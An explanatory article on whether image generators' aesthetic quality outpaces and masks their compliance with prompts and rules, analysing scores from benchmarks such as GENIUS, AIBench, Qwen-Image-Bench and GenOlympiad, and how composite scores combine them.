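# Aesthetic Quality and Rule Compliance in the Evaluation of Image Generators

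## What image benchmarks measure and what is claimed about them

An image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written instruction, called a prompt. Researchers use benchmarks to compare generators, each a fixed set of prompts and a method for scoring the pictures. Many recent benchmarks give one score for how good a picture looks and another for whether it does what the prompt required. Some researchers who build these benchmarks argue that generators have become much better at making good-looking pictures than at following prompts, and that the good looks now hide failures to follow the prompt.

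### A good-looking diagram with a wrong arrow

Scientific papers often explain a method with a diagram of boxes and arrows. *PaperBanana* (2026) presents a system that draws such diagrams automatically. The system plans a figure from a description of the method and a caption, passes the plan to an image generator, and uses another model, the critic, to look for mistakes. *PaperBanana* reports that the figures do well on aesthetics. Their most common errors are arrows that start or end at the wrong place or point the wrong way. The critic often misses these errors, which limits how far the system can correct itself.

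Suppose a method sends an encoder's output to a decoder, but the arrow in the figure runs from the decoder to the encoder. Even if both boxes are present, the labels are correct and the colors match, a reader who rebuilt the method from the figure would build something else. In biology, a similar error can turn a process into its opposite. *Can AI Draw Science?* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of two molecules in a cell, PTEN and PIP3. PTEN inhibits PIP3, so a figure that shows activation is wrong, even if it is tidy.

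These are logical errors, which are faults in an image's content. Smeared letters and overlapping boxes, by contrast, are faults in its rendering. Arrows are only one source of logical errors. *DisciplineGen-1M* (2026), which describes a large dataset of educational diagrams, gives its automatic reviewer a list of errors that also includes labels on the wrong element, inverted parts, and proportions so far off that the object falls into a different category. The reviewer must reject a figure for any factual error, however polished the figure is. A logical error can also occur within a single component. *SciFig* (2026), which presents another figure-drawing system, shows a figure with reasonable layout, spacing and arrows that contains a small graph with a missing node.

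Errors of this kind do reach publication. In February 2026, readers alerted Vincent Driessen to a diagram on Microsoft's Learn portal that closely resembled one he had drawn in 2010 to explain a way of organizing software versions. Driessen (2026) concluded that Microsoft had apparently run the original through an image generator. Some arrows were missing, others pointed the wrong way, and one label read "continvoucly morged." These errors quickly gave the image away, and Driessen also thought it ugly. It is less clear how many readers would have noticed the arrow errors in a clean, attractive figure with correct spelling.

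### Plausibility, beauty, adherence and compliance

Benchmarks need more precise terms than "looks right but is wrong" to describe the diagram with the reversed arrow, and they do not all use the same ones.

Visual plausibility is how well an image passes at a glance for a real photograph or a competent drawing, whatever its intended subject. The Microsoft diagram was ugly but had some visual plausibility, since the blog post *continvoucly morged value* describes a picture that looked familiar until one looked more closely. Parts of an image can also be plausible. *SciFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for scientific diagrams, describes "visually plausible but semantically unsupported connections," meaning arrows that seem to belong in the figure but correspond to nothing in the method. In photographic images, a closer look may instead reveal something physically impossible. *TerraVis* (Fu,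 Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of attractive pictures in which a cat merges with a shoe.

Aesthetic quality is a score for how good an image looks, but papers define it differently. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for composition, lighting, texture and overall artistic coherence, which is close to the everyday idea of beauty. *GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a more modest standard of correct anatomy, coherent lighting and no visible defects such as distorted limbs. A dull but flawless photograph of a parking lot would do well on the second definition and poorly on the first, so a high score for aesthetic quality in one benchmark may not mean much in another.

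Prompt adherence is how fully an image contains the objects, attributes and relations specified in the prompt. Xu and colleagues check these in order of priority, starting with whether the right objects are present in the right number, then their color, size, shape and material, then their positions, and finally actions and poses.

Rule compliance is whether an image obeys a specific rule or constraint in the task, including one that the generator has to infer or that contradicts common knowledge. For example, An and colleagues define a plain blue square as an instruction to remove a certain object, or state that an object's color determines its weight. The prompt does not describe what the picture should contain, so the generator has to work it out.

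Adherence to a prompt and compliance with rules can overlap. If a prompt asks for "an encoder, a decoder and an arrow between them," a figure with the arrow in either direction adheres to it. One direction is wrong only because of a separate rule that arrows follow the flow of data. If the prompt also specifies the direction, a reversed arrow violates both the prompt and the rule.

### How developers make an image generator

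Most of the generators in question start out by learning to remove noise. Xu and colleagues describe the version of this method behind Qwen-Image-2.0, a generator from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training begins with an image x₀ and its caption c. The training program mixes the image with random noise ε in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

At t = 0 this is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. A neural network v receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and has to predict the difference between the noise and the image, ε − x₀. The training program then adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error:

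‖v(xₜ, t, c) − (ε − x₀)‖²

The generator starts a new image from pure noise and a prompt, then uses the network's predictions to move step by step from t = 1 back to t = 0. In practice it works on a compressed representation of the image, which a separate network turns into pixels at the end.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers trained the network for 700,000 steps at low resolution and another 250,000 at increasing resolution. Before applying any reward, they then fine-tuned it for about 10,000 steps on images that they had filtered and selected by hand for high aesthetic quality.

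Rewards come in during post-training, the further training of a finished generator. Xu and colleagues give the reason for it: the noise-removal objective does not directly capture what people prefer, in which they include both texture and faithfulness to the prompt. The generator produces a group of images for one prompt, and reward models, which are models that learn from human judgments to score an image, rate each of them. The training program compares each image's reward R with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its group:

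A = (R − μ)/σ

It then makes images with a positive A more likely and images with a negative A less likely. What the generator gets better at depends on what R measures. Xu and colleagues use three rewards for text-to-image generation: one for alignment with the prompt, one for aesthetics, and one for portraits, which favors attractive faces and realistic skin. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), the report on another generator, also describes combining an aesthetic reward with an alignment reward. Post-training in these systems therefore targets alignment with the prompt as well as looks.

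Some generators predict an image piece by piece, as a language model predicts words, instead of removing noise. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) applies reward-based training to generators of this type. An explanation that depends on the details of noise removal may not apply to them.

### Four ways to score the images

The oldest image benchmarks relied on object detectors and similarity measures, according to the short history in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Most evaluations now use one or more of four methods, only some of which could detect a reversed arrow.

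Learned aesthetic scorers are models that output a number for visual appeal. One common design attaches a small network to an existing image encoder and trains it on human ratings. *AIBench* (Liao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for diagrams in computer science papers, uses a scorer called UniPercept, which rates composition, harmony and general appeal from 0 to 100. Scorers of this type receive only the image, not the method that the diagram is meant to depict, so two figures that differ only in the direction of one arrow should get almost the same score.

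Model judges are vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. A researcher writes instructions, and the judge returns a score or a choice. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) gives a sample prompt that describes the judge as an expert in alignment and aesthetics, lists criteria such as balanced composition, color harmony and sharp focus, and asks it to choose between two images. An and colleagues give their judge more help with content, through a human-written hint specifying what a correct image must contain, and the judge awards 0, 1 or 2 points. Liao and colleagues object to having one judge score logic and looks at the same time, because the resulting numbers can mix factual errors with matters of taste, a problem they call "metric ambiguity."

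A third method breaks the evaluation into questions about the image. In *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025), each prompt comes with a checklist, and a model answers one yes/no question at a time so that the questions do not interfere with each other. Liao and colleagues use multiple-choice questions. They have a language model convert the text of a paper into a graph, with components as nodes and data flows as directed edges, and then generate questions from it, which experts review. The questions cover whether a component is present, whether its output goes to the right place, and the phases or overall purpose of the method. The model that answers receives only the generated figure, so it cannot fill in a missing connection from the paper. A reversed arrow should change some of the answers if a question covers it, but errors that no question covers do not affect the score.

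Finally, people can compare two images made from the same prompt and vote for one. Leaderboards turn many such votes into ratings, often with the Elo system from chess. A single vote does not record the reason for the choice. Xu and colleagues had annotators judge pairs of images by a strict order of priority: match with the prompt, then structural distortions, then texture, then aesthetic appeal. But they note that images from strong generators usually pass the first two checks, so the comparison usually comes down to texture and appeal. One remedy is to collect separate votes on different attributes. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) has people compare images on six, including aesthetics, anatomy, the presence of the right objects and the relations between them.

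### Three claims that can be true separately

An and colleagues sharply criticize current generators for an "illusion of competence" and suggest that developers have optimized them for visual plausibility at the expense of logic. This criticism contains three claims.

The first claim is that scores for appearance and scores for compliance dissociate. This can mean that generators score high on one and low on the other, or that the generators with the best-looking images are not the ones that follow rules best. The two versions need different evidence, because a gap between two averages depends partly on how hard the tasks are and how lenient each scale is, while a difference in rankings depends on these less.

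Masking is the claim that an attractive appearance causes the evaluator, whether a person, a judge or a total score, to miss an error or give it too little weight. *SciDiagBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this of model judges: visual presentation is salient and logical errors are harder to perceive, so a judge may conflate the two and give too high an overall score.

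The remaining claim is that training generators to produce good-looking images causes the logical errors, or at least lets them persist.

Dissociation and masking can each occur without the other. If a judge gives a diagram 95 points for looks and 40 for logic, the judge has evidently noticed many of the errors, so a large measured gap even counts against masking, at least for that judge. Looks and compliance could also rise together across all generators while people still overlooked a reversed arrow more often in a polished figure than in a plain one. Comparing images with the same content but different polish would test for masking. The figure-drawing component of *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) suggests what such a pair might look like. Agents write code that produces a plain diagram, an image model restyles it, and the system audits the restyled version against the plain one.

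The causal claim is independent of both. Generators might score worse on rules simply because rules are harder, whether or not they were trained for looks. Conversely, post-training could raise a generator's appearance score from 80 to 85 and lower its compliance score from 95 to 85. The training would then have damaged compliance, even though the two scores would be equal and even if every judge saw every error.

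### Displacement and neglect

The phrase "at the expense of" has two possible meanings, which call for different evidence. It could mean displacement, where training for looks makes compliance worse than it was, or neglect, where looks improve but compliance stays the same because nothing in the training improves it.

Suppose a generator scores 60 on looks and 40 on compliance before post-training, and 80 on looks afterwards. We call it displacement if compliance has dropped to 30, and neglect if it is still at 40. Both widen the gap between looks and compliance, and someone who tests only the finished generator cannot tell them apart. Comparing generators from different companies does not help much, since they also differ in size, training data and many other ways.

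To show displacement, researchers need to test the same generator on the same tasks before and after training it for looks, and find a drop in compliance. Ideally they would also train a copy for just as long on some other reward, to check whether any further training lowers compliance. A flat compliance score is consistent with neglect, but the generator may also be unable to follow such rules whatever the reward. To rule this out, researchers need a training run that rewards compliance and succeeds in raising it.

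Using alignment rewards does not rule out neglect of rules that a generator has to infer from the task. The reward that Xu and colleagues describe covers objects, attributes, positions and poses, and a generator could improve on all of these without getting better at following such rules.

Displacement and neglect also require different fixes. Under displacement, developers could recover some compliance by weakening the aesthetic reward. Under neglect, weakening it would make the diagrams uglier and leave the arrows wrong, so developers would need to add a reward or training data for correctness.

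A trade-off between looks and logic could also exist without any training. Liao and colleagues suggest that more text and more complex layouts make a diagram more complete but less attractive, and that people who draw figures by hand face the same conflict. If they are right, training a generator for looks might lower compliance simply by teaching it to draw emptier figures. That would still be displacement, but the errors would mostly be missing parts, and it would not explain why an arrow points the wrong way.

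## Benchmarks that score appearance and compliance separately

Dissociation is the easiest of the three claims to test, since any benchmark that scores appearance and compliance separately provides the data. An and colleagues base their phrase "illusion of competence" on scores from GENIUS, a benchmark they released in February 2026.

### High marks for looks, lower marks for rules

GENIUS contains 510 tasks written by experts. Each task supplies a rule or pattern in a mix of text and images, and the generator must apply it instead of relying on general knowledge. In 86 tasks, the generator is given pictures in different styles along with a user's preferences, and must infer which style to use. Another 213 tasks assign a new meaning to a symbol or to a patch of an image. The remaining 211 either replace an established fact with an invented one or use an ambiguous expression, such as "a green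 hand," which can mean a novice or a hand with green skin.

One symbolic task, for example, defines a function f that makes an object melt, so a picture of f applied to an object should show that object melting. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, judges each picture by comparing it with the human-written hint. It also scores aesthetic quality on the same scale of 0 to 2, under separate instructions. If a task includes reference images, it scores visual consistency too, which is whether the objects in those images keep their identity. An and colleagues convert the points to percentages.

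They tested 12 generators. Nano Banana, GPT-Image and Seedream are commercial products from Google, OpenAI and ByteDance, and the other seven are open models. These are the scores on two of the five types of task:

| Generator | Symbolic: rules | Symbolic: looks | Implicit pattern: rules | Implicit pattern: looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 71.38 | 92.11 | 66.86 | 96.51 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 62.91 | 94.37 | 70.00 | 97.06 |
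| Nano Banana | 60.46 | 90.20 | 56.47 | 94.12 |
| GPT-Image | 58.82 | 93.79 | 58.14 | 93.60 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 21.57 | 84.64 | 12.05 | 96.39 |
| Qwen-Image | 36.18 | 71.05 | 36.18 | 71.05 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 35.76 | 87.09 | 34.30 | 88.95 |
| Emu3.5-Image | 34.97 | 86.93 | 41.86 | 83.72 |
| Bagel | 29.61 | 76.32 | 26.74 | 84.30 |
| OmniGen2 | 25.33 | 77.96 | 29.07 | 76.16 |
| GLM-Image | 22.37 | 87.50 | 32.94 | 93.53 |
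| NextStep-1 | 11.33 | 21.67 | 10.74 | 25.12 |

An and colleagues conclude that "aesthetic fidelity masks deep logical deficiencies." Nano Banana Pro, the best generator overall, scores 92.11 for appearance and 71.38 for rule compliance on the symbolic tasks. Seedream 4.0 has the widest gap, scoring 96.39 for appearance and 12.05 for rule compliance on the implicit-pattern tasks.

All 12 generators have higher average scores for appearance than for rule compliance on all five types of task. But saying that their images "consistently" look good is an overstatement, because NextStep-1 never reaches 30 for appearance, and six of the seven open generators score below 60 for appearance on the tasks with image patches.

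### What the size of the gap depends on

Scores for looks and rules in GENIUS are not directly comparable, because the judge is told to grade rules much more strictly. A generator that scores 92 for looks and 71 for rules is therefore not necessarily better at looks. For rules, the judge cannot give full marks if the hint specifies three buttons and the picture has four, or if it specifies crimson and the picture has bright red. For looks, the judge should give full marks despite a tiny flaw as long as the overall impression is professional, and it cannot give 0 if the parts are mostly in the right place. A picture with one wrong shade of red and one slightly soft shadow could get 50% for rules and 100% for looks.

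The choice of judge also affects the size of the gap between a generator's two scores, much more than it affects the ranking of the generators. When An and colleagues rescored the pictures with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, Nano Banana Pro's gap shrank from 21 points to 13 on the symbolic tasks but grew from 38 to 61 on the tasks that contradict common knowledge. The overall ranking, in which appearance counts for only a twentieth of the score, hardly changed, with GLM-Image and Seedream 4.0 swapping places near the bottom.

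Seedream 4.0 apparently made almost no proper use of the reference images, which may explain its extreme result. On the same implicit-pattern tasks, it scored only 0.70 out of 100 for visual consistency, and the judge gives 0 for consistency when the picture shows a different subject or copies the reference image exactly. A neat picture of the wrong thing can still get full marks for looks. Seedream 4.5 received its inputs in the same format and scored 70.00 for rules, 58 points more than Seedream 4.0, with almost the same score for looks.

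To check the judge, An and colleagues had five experts rate 100 pictures from Nano Banana Pro and Bagel. The correlation between the experts' ratings and the judge's was 0.963 for one generator and 0.966 for the other. An and colleagues describe the correlation as global, across all samples, so it may pool the scores for looks, rules and consistency, which could inflate it. Suppose the judge and the experts all give every picture 2 points for looks, while their rule scores are set by separate coin flips to either 0 or 1. The judge's rule scores would be unrelated to the experts', but the correlation across all the scores would still be 0.82 because the scores for looks are always higher than those for rules.

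However, they also report that the judge's average error on individual metrics was only 0.06 to 0.11 points, much less than the half-point error a coin-flipping judge would make on rules. The check cannot show whether the two scales are equally strict, because the experts used the same criteria as the judge.

The table also seems to contain an error. Qwen-Image has the same scores for rules, consistency and looks on the symbolic tasks as on the implicit-pattern tasks, but the second judge's scores for the two differ. The repeated figures probably belong to the symbolic tasks. One of them, 36.18%, is 110 points out of 304, and Nano Banana Pro's 71.38% on the symbolic tasks is 217 out of 304. No whole number of points gives 36.18% on the 86 implicit-pattern tasks.

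### A benchmark where the gap runs the other way

AIBench, Liao and colleagues' benchmark for diagrams in computer science papers, appeared in March 2026. It covers 300 papers from four 2025 conferences and has 5,704 multiple-choice questions at four levels: component (32%), topology (30%), phase (21%) and semantics (17%). Topology questions are about where each output goes, and phase questions are about larger structures such as parallel branches and feedback loops. Before experts reviewed the questions, Liao and colleagues discarded papers if a model could not answer enough of the questions correctly from the original figures. They also removed questions that a stronger model got wrong even with the paper's text.

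The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each level, the mean of the four logic levels, and the aesthetic score from UniPercept, a separate model:

| Source of the figures | Component | Topology | Phase | Semantics | Mean logic | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 82.7 | 58.0 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 74.8 | 51.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 87.8 | 74.8 | 82.7 | 88.5 | 83.5 | 55.0 |
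| Seedream 5.0 | 82.9 | 72.8 | 72.1 | 86.5 | 78.6 | 51.8 |
| Wan 2.6 | 68.6 | 56.1 | 72.6 | 80.4 | 69.4 | 51.5 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 66.2 | 50.9 | 56.0 | 77.6 | 62.7 | 57.5 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 67.9 | 52.4 | 48.1 | 74.5 | 60.7 | 55.5 |
| Z-Image | 25.6 | 34.4 | 57.4 | 54.0 | 42.9 | 36.7 |
| Emu3.5 | 31.0 | 29.9 | 43.5 | 57.8 | 40.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 32.3 | 29.1 | 40.0 | 56.4 | 39.4 | 56.5 |
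| FLUX2-dev | 23.4 | 24.8 | 52.6 | 46.5 | 36.8 | 42.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 21.9 | 24.3 | 44.8 | 42.2 | 33.3 | 32.7 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 3.1 | 21.4 | 31.5 | 3.7 | 14.9 | 32.9 |
| BAGEL | 1.2 | 10.3 | 27.4 | 3.1 | 10.5 | 37.2 |
| OmniGen2 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 14.1 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 36.1 |
| BLIP3o-NEXT | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 47.2 |

In this table, Nano Banana Pro scores 28 points higher for logic than for looks, and the other four closed generators (Seedream 5.0, Wan 2.6, GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 4.5) also score higher for logic. The aesthetic model gives few high scores, with an average of just 51.1 for the published figures, and this is a more likely explanation for the gap than developers neglecting beauty.

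A high logic score partly reflects how completely a figure depicts the text. The figures from published papers support correct answers to only 58% of the topology questions, and two generators have higher overall scores. Liao and colleagues explain that human authors leave out components their readers can take for granted, while the best generators draw everything in the text.

This matters for the paper's claim that logic and aesthetics are "somewhat of a trade-off." Its main example is GPT-Image-1.5, which scores highest for aesthetics among the closed generators but has their second-lowest mean logic score. The paper notes that this model puts less information into each figure, which makes the layout cleaner. Nano Banana Pro draws denser figures and scores 21 points higher for logic and 2.5 points lower for aesthetics. If this is a trade-off, the aesthetic loss is small compared with the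 gain in logic. Qwen-Image-2512 improved on Qwen-Image in both respects, by 6 points for logic and 24 for aesthetics.

### Do the best-looking generators also follow rules best?

Rankings avoid the problem of comparing points on two different scales. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. For n generators without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a generator's rank for looks and its rank for compliance. The result is +1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

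For the 12 generators on the symbolic tasks of GENIUS, the squared rank differences add up to 84, so ρ is +0.71. Qwen-Image contributes 36 of the 84 because it ranks fifth for rules and eleventh for looks. Without it, ρ rises to +0.81. The correlations on the other four task types range from +0.59 to +0.94, and the second judge's scores on the symbolic tasks give +0.69. On AIBench, the correlation between mean logic and aesthetics is +0.64 across all 14 generators.

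Scores for looks and compliance can be positively correlated even when there is a large gap between them. If three generators score 80, 85 and 90 for looks and 20, 25 and 30 for compliance, each has a gap of 60 points, but both scores rank the generators in the same order, so the rank correlation ρ is +1. In GENIUS, generators that make better-looking images tend to follow rules better, even though all of them score lower on compliance than on looks.

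This does not rule out a trade-off. More computing power, better data or stronger language models may improve both appearance and compliance, which could hide a conflict between them. Much of the correlation on AIBench comes from the difference between closed and open generators, since the closed ones do better on logic and usually on looks. ρ is only +0.25 among the nine open generators and −0.5 among the five closed ones.

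The negative correlation fits the trade-off the paper describes, but it comes from only five generators. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero, in either direction, would occur about 45% of the time. For the five closed generators in GENIUS, the correlation on the symbolic tasks is +0.5.

### Appearance also has hard parts

In May 2026, Li and colleagues released Qwen-Image-Bench, which tests 18 generators on 1,000 prompts. They trained a judge model on more than 130,000 human-labeled pairs of prompts and images. It checks each picture on up to 56 facets and rates each facet as a fail (0 points), a pass (60) or an "excel" (100). The facets fall into five groups: quality, aesthetics, alignment with the prompt, fidelity to the real world, and creative generation.

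The gap almost disappears at the group level. On the Chinese prompts, GPT Image 2 scores 67.53 for aesthetics and 65.85 for alignment, and Nano Banana 2 scores 61.08 and 62.40. Across the 18 generators, the rank correlation between aesthetics and alignment is +0.95. Alignment here mostly means prompt adherence, so this result is weak evidence about rules that a generator has to infer. The same judge also scores both groups, which may make them look more closely related than they are.

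There are much larger differences between individual facets. Averages for camera style, cinematic style and art design are all above 66. On five other facets, no generator reaches 44:

| Facet | Group | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomical fidelity | Aesthetics | 20.9 |
| Physical logic | Quality | 31.9 |
| Objects | Real-world fidelity | 41.9 |
| Animals | Real-world fidelity | 42.6 |
| Contact interaction | Alignment | 43.3 |

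The two lowest are in the groups for aesthetics and quality. Since a pass is worth 60 points, an average of 20.9 means even the best generator fails on anatomy in at least 65% of the pictures where the facet applies. The aesthetic score in GENIUS also takes anatomy into account, but Nano Banana Pro scores above 90 on it for every type of task. A high aesthetic score in GENIUS therefore doesn't show that generators have mastered anatomy.

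Li and colleagues describe a "perception-to-cognition frontier." In their view, generators can reproduce visual patterns from their training data but do badly where a picture requires implicit knowledge of bodies, physics or spatial structure. This may describe the problem better than a contrast between appearance and logic, since a hand with six fingers is both ugly and wrong. But it does not fit all of their results, because GPT Image 2 scores above 84 on information visualization, which they count as a matter of reasoning and knowledge.

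Their scores are also relevant to the trade-off that Liao and colleagues describe. From Seedream 4.5 to Seedream 5.0, quality fell from 54.41 to 52.55 and aesthetics from 58.72 to 58.40, while alignment rose by 1.6 points and creative generation by 4.7. AIBench shows a similar pattern for the same two versions, with looks falling by 3.7 points and logic rising by 18. Li and colleagues suggest that ByteDance prioritized creative abilities over basic image quality. If so, the developer gave up some appearance to gain compliance, the opposite of the usual complaint. However, both papers cite the Lite version of Seedream 5.0, so a difference in model size might also explain the lower scores for looks.

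### Trade-offs within one generator

All of these correlations compare generators with one another. A single generator could still face a conflict if its more realistic pictures tended to have more errors. Zhang, Xie and colleagues looked for such conflicts picture by picture in *Trade-offs in Image Generation*, a 2025 paper from the computer vision conference ICCV. They tested 14 generators on ten dimensions, including realism, aesthetics, content (the right objects and scene) and relation (the right spatial and logical relationships). Each of their 40,200 test cases targets two dimensions at once.

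In one example, a picture from the generator Janus-Pro shows the correct relations and scores 0.70 for relation but only 0.25 for realism. Another prompt asks for a couple with the man to the left of the woman. The picture reverses their positions and scores 0.44 for relation and 0.76 for realism.

The scores come from a model judge that chooses a rating word t, such as "good," "medium" or "bad." Zhang and colleagues use the probability p(t) that the judge assigns to each word, together with a weight s(t) that runs from 0 for the worst word to 1 for the best:

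S′ = max p(t) × Σ s(t)p(t)

The first factor lowers the score when the judge is unsure, so a picture that is probably better can get a lower score. A picture that the judge is certain is "medium" scores 0.5, but if the judge is evenly split between "good" and "medium," the score is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

For each pair of dimensions, Zhang and colleagues then sort the pattern of scores into one of four types:

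- **Synergy:** at least 80% of the pictures score above a threshold on both dimensions.
- **Bottleneck:** at least half score below a threshold on both.
- **Tilt:** among the pictures in neither of those regions, at least 1.5 times as many lie on one side of a regression line as on the other.
- **Dispersion:** none of the above applies, and the rank correlation is 0.7 or lower.

They find synergy between realism, originality and content in text-to-image generation. Aesthetics also tends to go together with originality, and in some cases with content. Realism and relation show dispersion in some of their maps, which fits the example of the couple. But a correlation of +0.6 between two dimensions would also count as dispersion, so dispersion doesn't establish that more realism means worse relations. In their table, generators that score higher on aesthetics again tend to score higher on relation,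 with a rank correlation of about +0.66 across seven text-to-image generators.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that realism, originality and content improve together because developers optimize for standard benchmarks, which measure all three, while abilities that nobody measures fall behind. If so, those abilities lag because developers neglect them, not because the other improvements come at their expense. But the researchers scored finished generators, so they can't show how training produced the pattern.

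### Pictures drawn by code

Rankings differ most clearly when a benchmark includes language models that draw by writing code. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 prompts with strict, checkable requirements, such as a picture of 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat whose needle points toward the setting sun. A picture first has to pass some easy questions, such as whether the dice are clearly visible, or it gets 0. For most of the hard questions, a model marks the relevant objects with boxes or lines, and a program then counts the boxes or checks whether the lines meet. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which a picture meets every hard requirement, while the relaxed score gives partial credit. A separate judge, GPT-4.1, rates aesthetics from 0 to 10.

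| System | Aesthetics | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (code) | 4.61 | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (code) | 4.61 | 37.5 | 52.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 5.08 | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 4.62 | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 5.51 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana | 2.99 | 5.5 | 15.3 |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write a web page whose code draws the picture. They have the highest compliance scores, but GPT-Image-2.5 and Nano Banana Pro produce better-looking images. Across the six systems, rankings by strict score and by aesthetics are essentially unrelated, with a rank correlation of about −0.06. Seedream 5.0 Pro and GPT-6 Astra have nearly the same aesthetic score, although their strict scores differ by 25 points.

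In AIBench, similarly, diagrams made from code written by Gemini 2.5 Flash had a mean logic score of 85.3, slightly above Nano Banana Pro's, but scored only 43.1 for aesthetics, compared with Nano Banana Pro's 55.0. *CAGE* (2026) describes an "accuracy-aesthetics dilemma" in school diagrams and argues that no single existing approach resolves it. Its benchmark of 400 prompts in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics measures visual quality against professional educational illustrations. To measure accuracy, it uses text-recognition software to check whether the required labels appear in the picture. A label on the wrong organ would still count as correct, so this test would miss many logical errors.

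These comparisons show that the drawing method matters. Code can place exactly 23 dice and compute their sum, but it is poorly suited to drawing fur or sunlight. This difference would produce a trade-off between methods even if no developer had trained an image generator for looks.

### How the gap has changed with newer generators

RISEBench, a test of image editing that requires reasoning, allows a comparison across several releases. *RS-Gen* (2026) gives separate scores for reasoning about the instruction and for visual plausibility:

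| Generator | Instruction reasoning | Visual plausibility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 62.8 | 94.9 | 32.1 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 69.7 | 94.9 | 25.2 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 73.8 | 94.9 | 21.1 |
| Nano Banana | 61.2 | 91.3 | 30.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 77.0 | 94.4 | 17.4 |

The gap between plausibility and reasoning has narrowed by about a third for OpenAI's generators and by more than 40% for Google's. Nearly all of the change comes from better reasoning, because plausibility was already close to the maximum. OpenAI's accuracy on the logical tasks also rose, from 10.6% to 21.2% and then to 34.1%. The company's overall accuracy rose from 30.0% to 51.4%, then fell to 49.4% because GPT-Image-2 was slightly worse than GPT-Image-1.5 at preserving the appearance of the original image. Across 17 generators in the same table, reasoning and plausibility have a rank correlation of +0.84.

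The stronger generator also has the narrower gap between accuracy and image quality on T2I-ReasonBench, which tests idioms, text in images, entities and science. *Generation Navigator* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scores 78.7 for accuracy and 95.8 for image quality, while the open generator Qwen-Image scores 57.8 for accuracy. The paper lists Qwen-Image's overall quality score as 87.5, which must be a mistake, because its four category scores range from 84.3 to 85.8. The mean of those scores is 85.0, which gives Qwen-Image a gap of 27 points, compared with 17 for GPT-4o.

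Aesthetic scores have also kept rising where the scale leaves room. On Qwen-Image-Bench, aesthetics rose from 55.1 for GPT Image 1 to 60.9 for GPT Image 1.5 and 67.5 for GPT Image 2, while alignment rose from 56.3 to 61.7 to 65.9. In the results from Hu and colleagues, Nano Banana Pro beats the original Nano Banana by 2.1 points out of 10 for aesthetics and by 18 points on the strict score. Scores again depend heavily on the scale. For aesthetics, the judge used by Hu and colleagues gives the original Nano Banana 2.99 out of 10, while the judge in GENIUS gives it at least 90 out of 100 on every type of task.

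Newer generators improve unevenly. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), which presents the RISEBench++ benchmark, divides tasks about change over time into narrow categories and reports accuracy for each. GPT-Image-2.5 Flare's accuracy ranges from 25% to 87.5% across these categories, and Nano Banana 2's from 25% to 100%. Some categories probably contain only a few tasks, so the extremes may be partly due to chance. Hu and colleagues find that from GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score rose from 11.4 to 30.4 for text in images, but only from 3.9 to 6.8 for knowledge of the world.

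Researchers keep writing harder tests. Hu and colleagues note that scores on GenEval, an early test of prompt adherence, have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90, and that GPT-Image-2 gets a strict score of 74.6% on GenExam, a newer test based on school and university subjects. For their own test, they chose prompts that are difficult for current generators, so GPT-Image-2.5's strict score of 14.9 does not estimate how often it fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's strict scores on these prompts have still risen with every release, from 5.2 to 6.0, 10.2 and 14.9.

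## How separate scores are combined into one number

A total score depends heavily on how the separate scores are combined, as the gap between strict and relaxed scores on GenOlympiad shows. Many benchmarks also include an appearance score in the total.

A composite score of this kind can mask errors in two ways, either of which can occur without the other. It can inflate scores, so that a generator that breaks most rules still gets a respectable one. It can also distort the ranking, placing a generator above one that follows rules better.

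### Four ways to combine scores

The most common rule is the weighted mean. For scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the total is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In GENIUS, An and colleagues weight rule compliance, visual consistency and aesthetic quality in the ratio 6 : 3.5 : 0.5, so appearance counts for 5% of the total. Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, test whether generators can use knowledge that the prompt only hints at, for example by asking for Einstein's favorite musical instrument. A model judge gives each picture 0 to 2 points for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, and the total is

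WiScore = (0.7 × consistency + 0.2 × realism + 0.1 × aesthetics) / 2

One WISE prompt describes a candle in space, where there is no oxygen to keep it burning. A picture with an ordinary flame gets 0 for consistency, so its total cannot exceed 0.3 out of 1, however beautiful and realistic it is.

The ratio of two weights determines how many points on one score make up for a lost point on the other. In WISE, it takes seven extra points for aesthetics to make up for one lost point for consistency. In GENIUS, it takes twelve to make up for one lost point for rule compliance.

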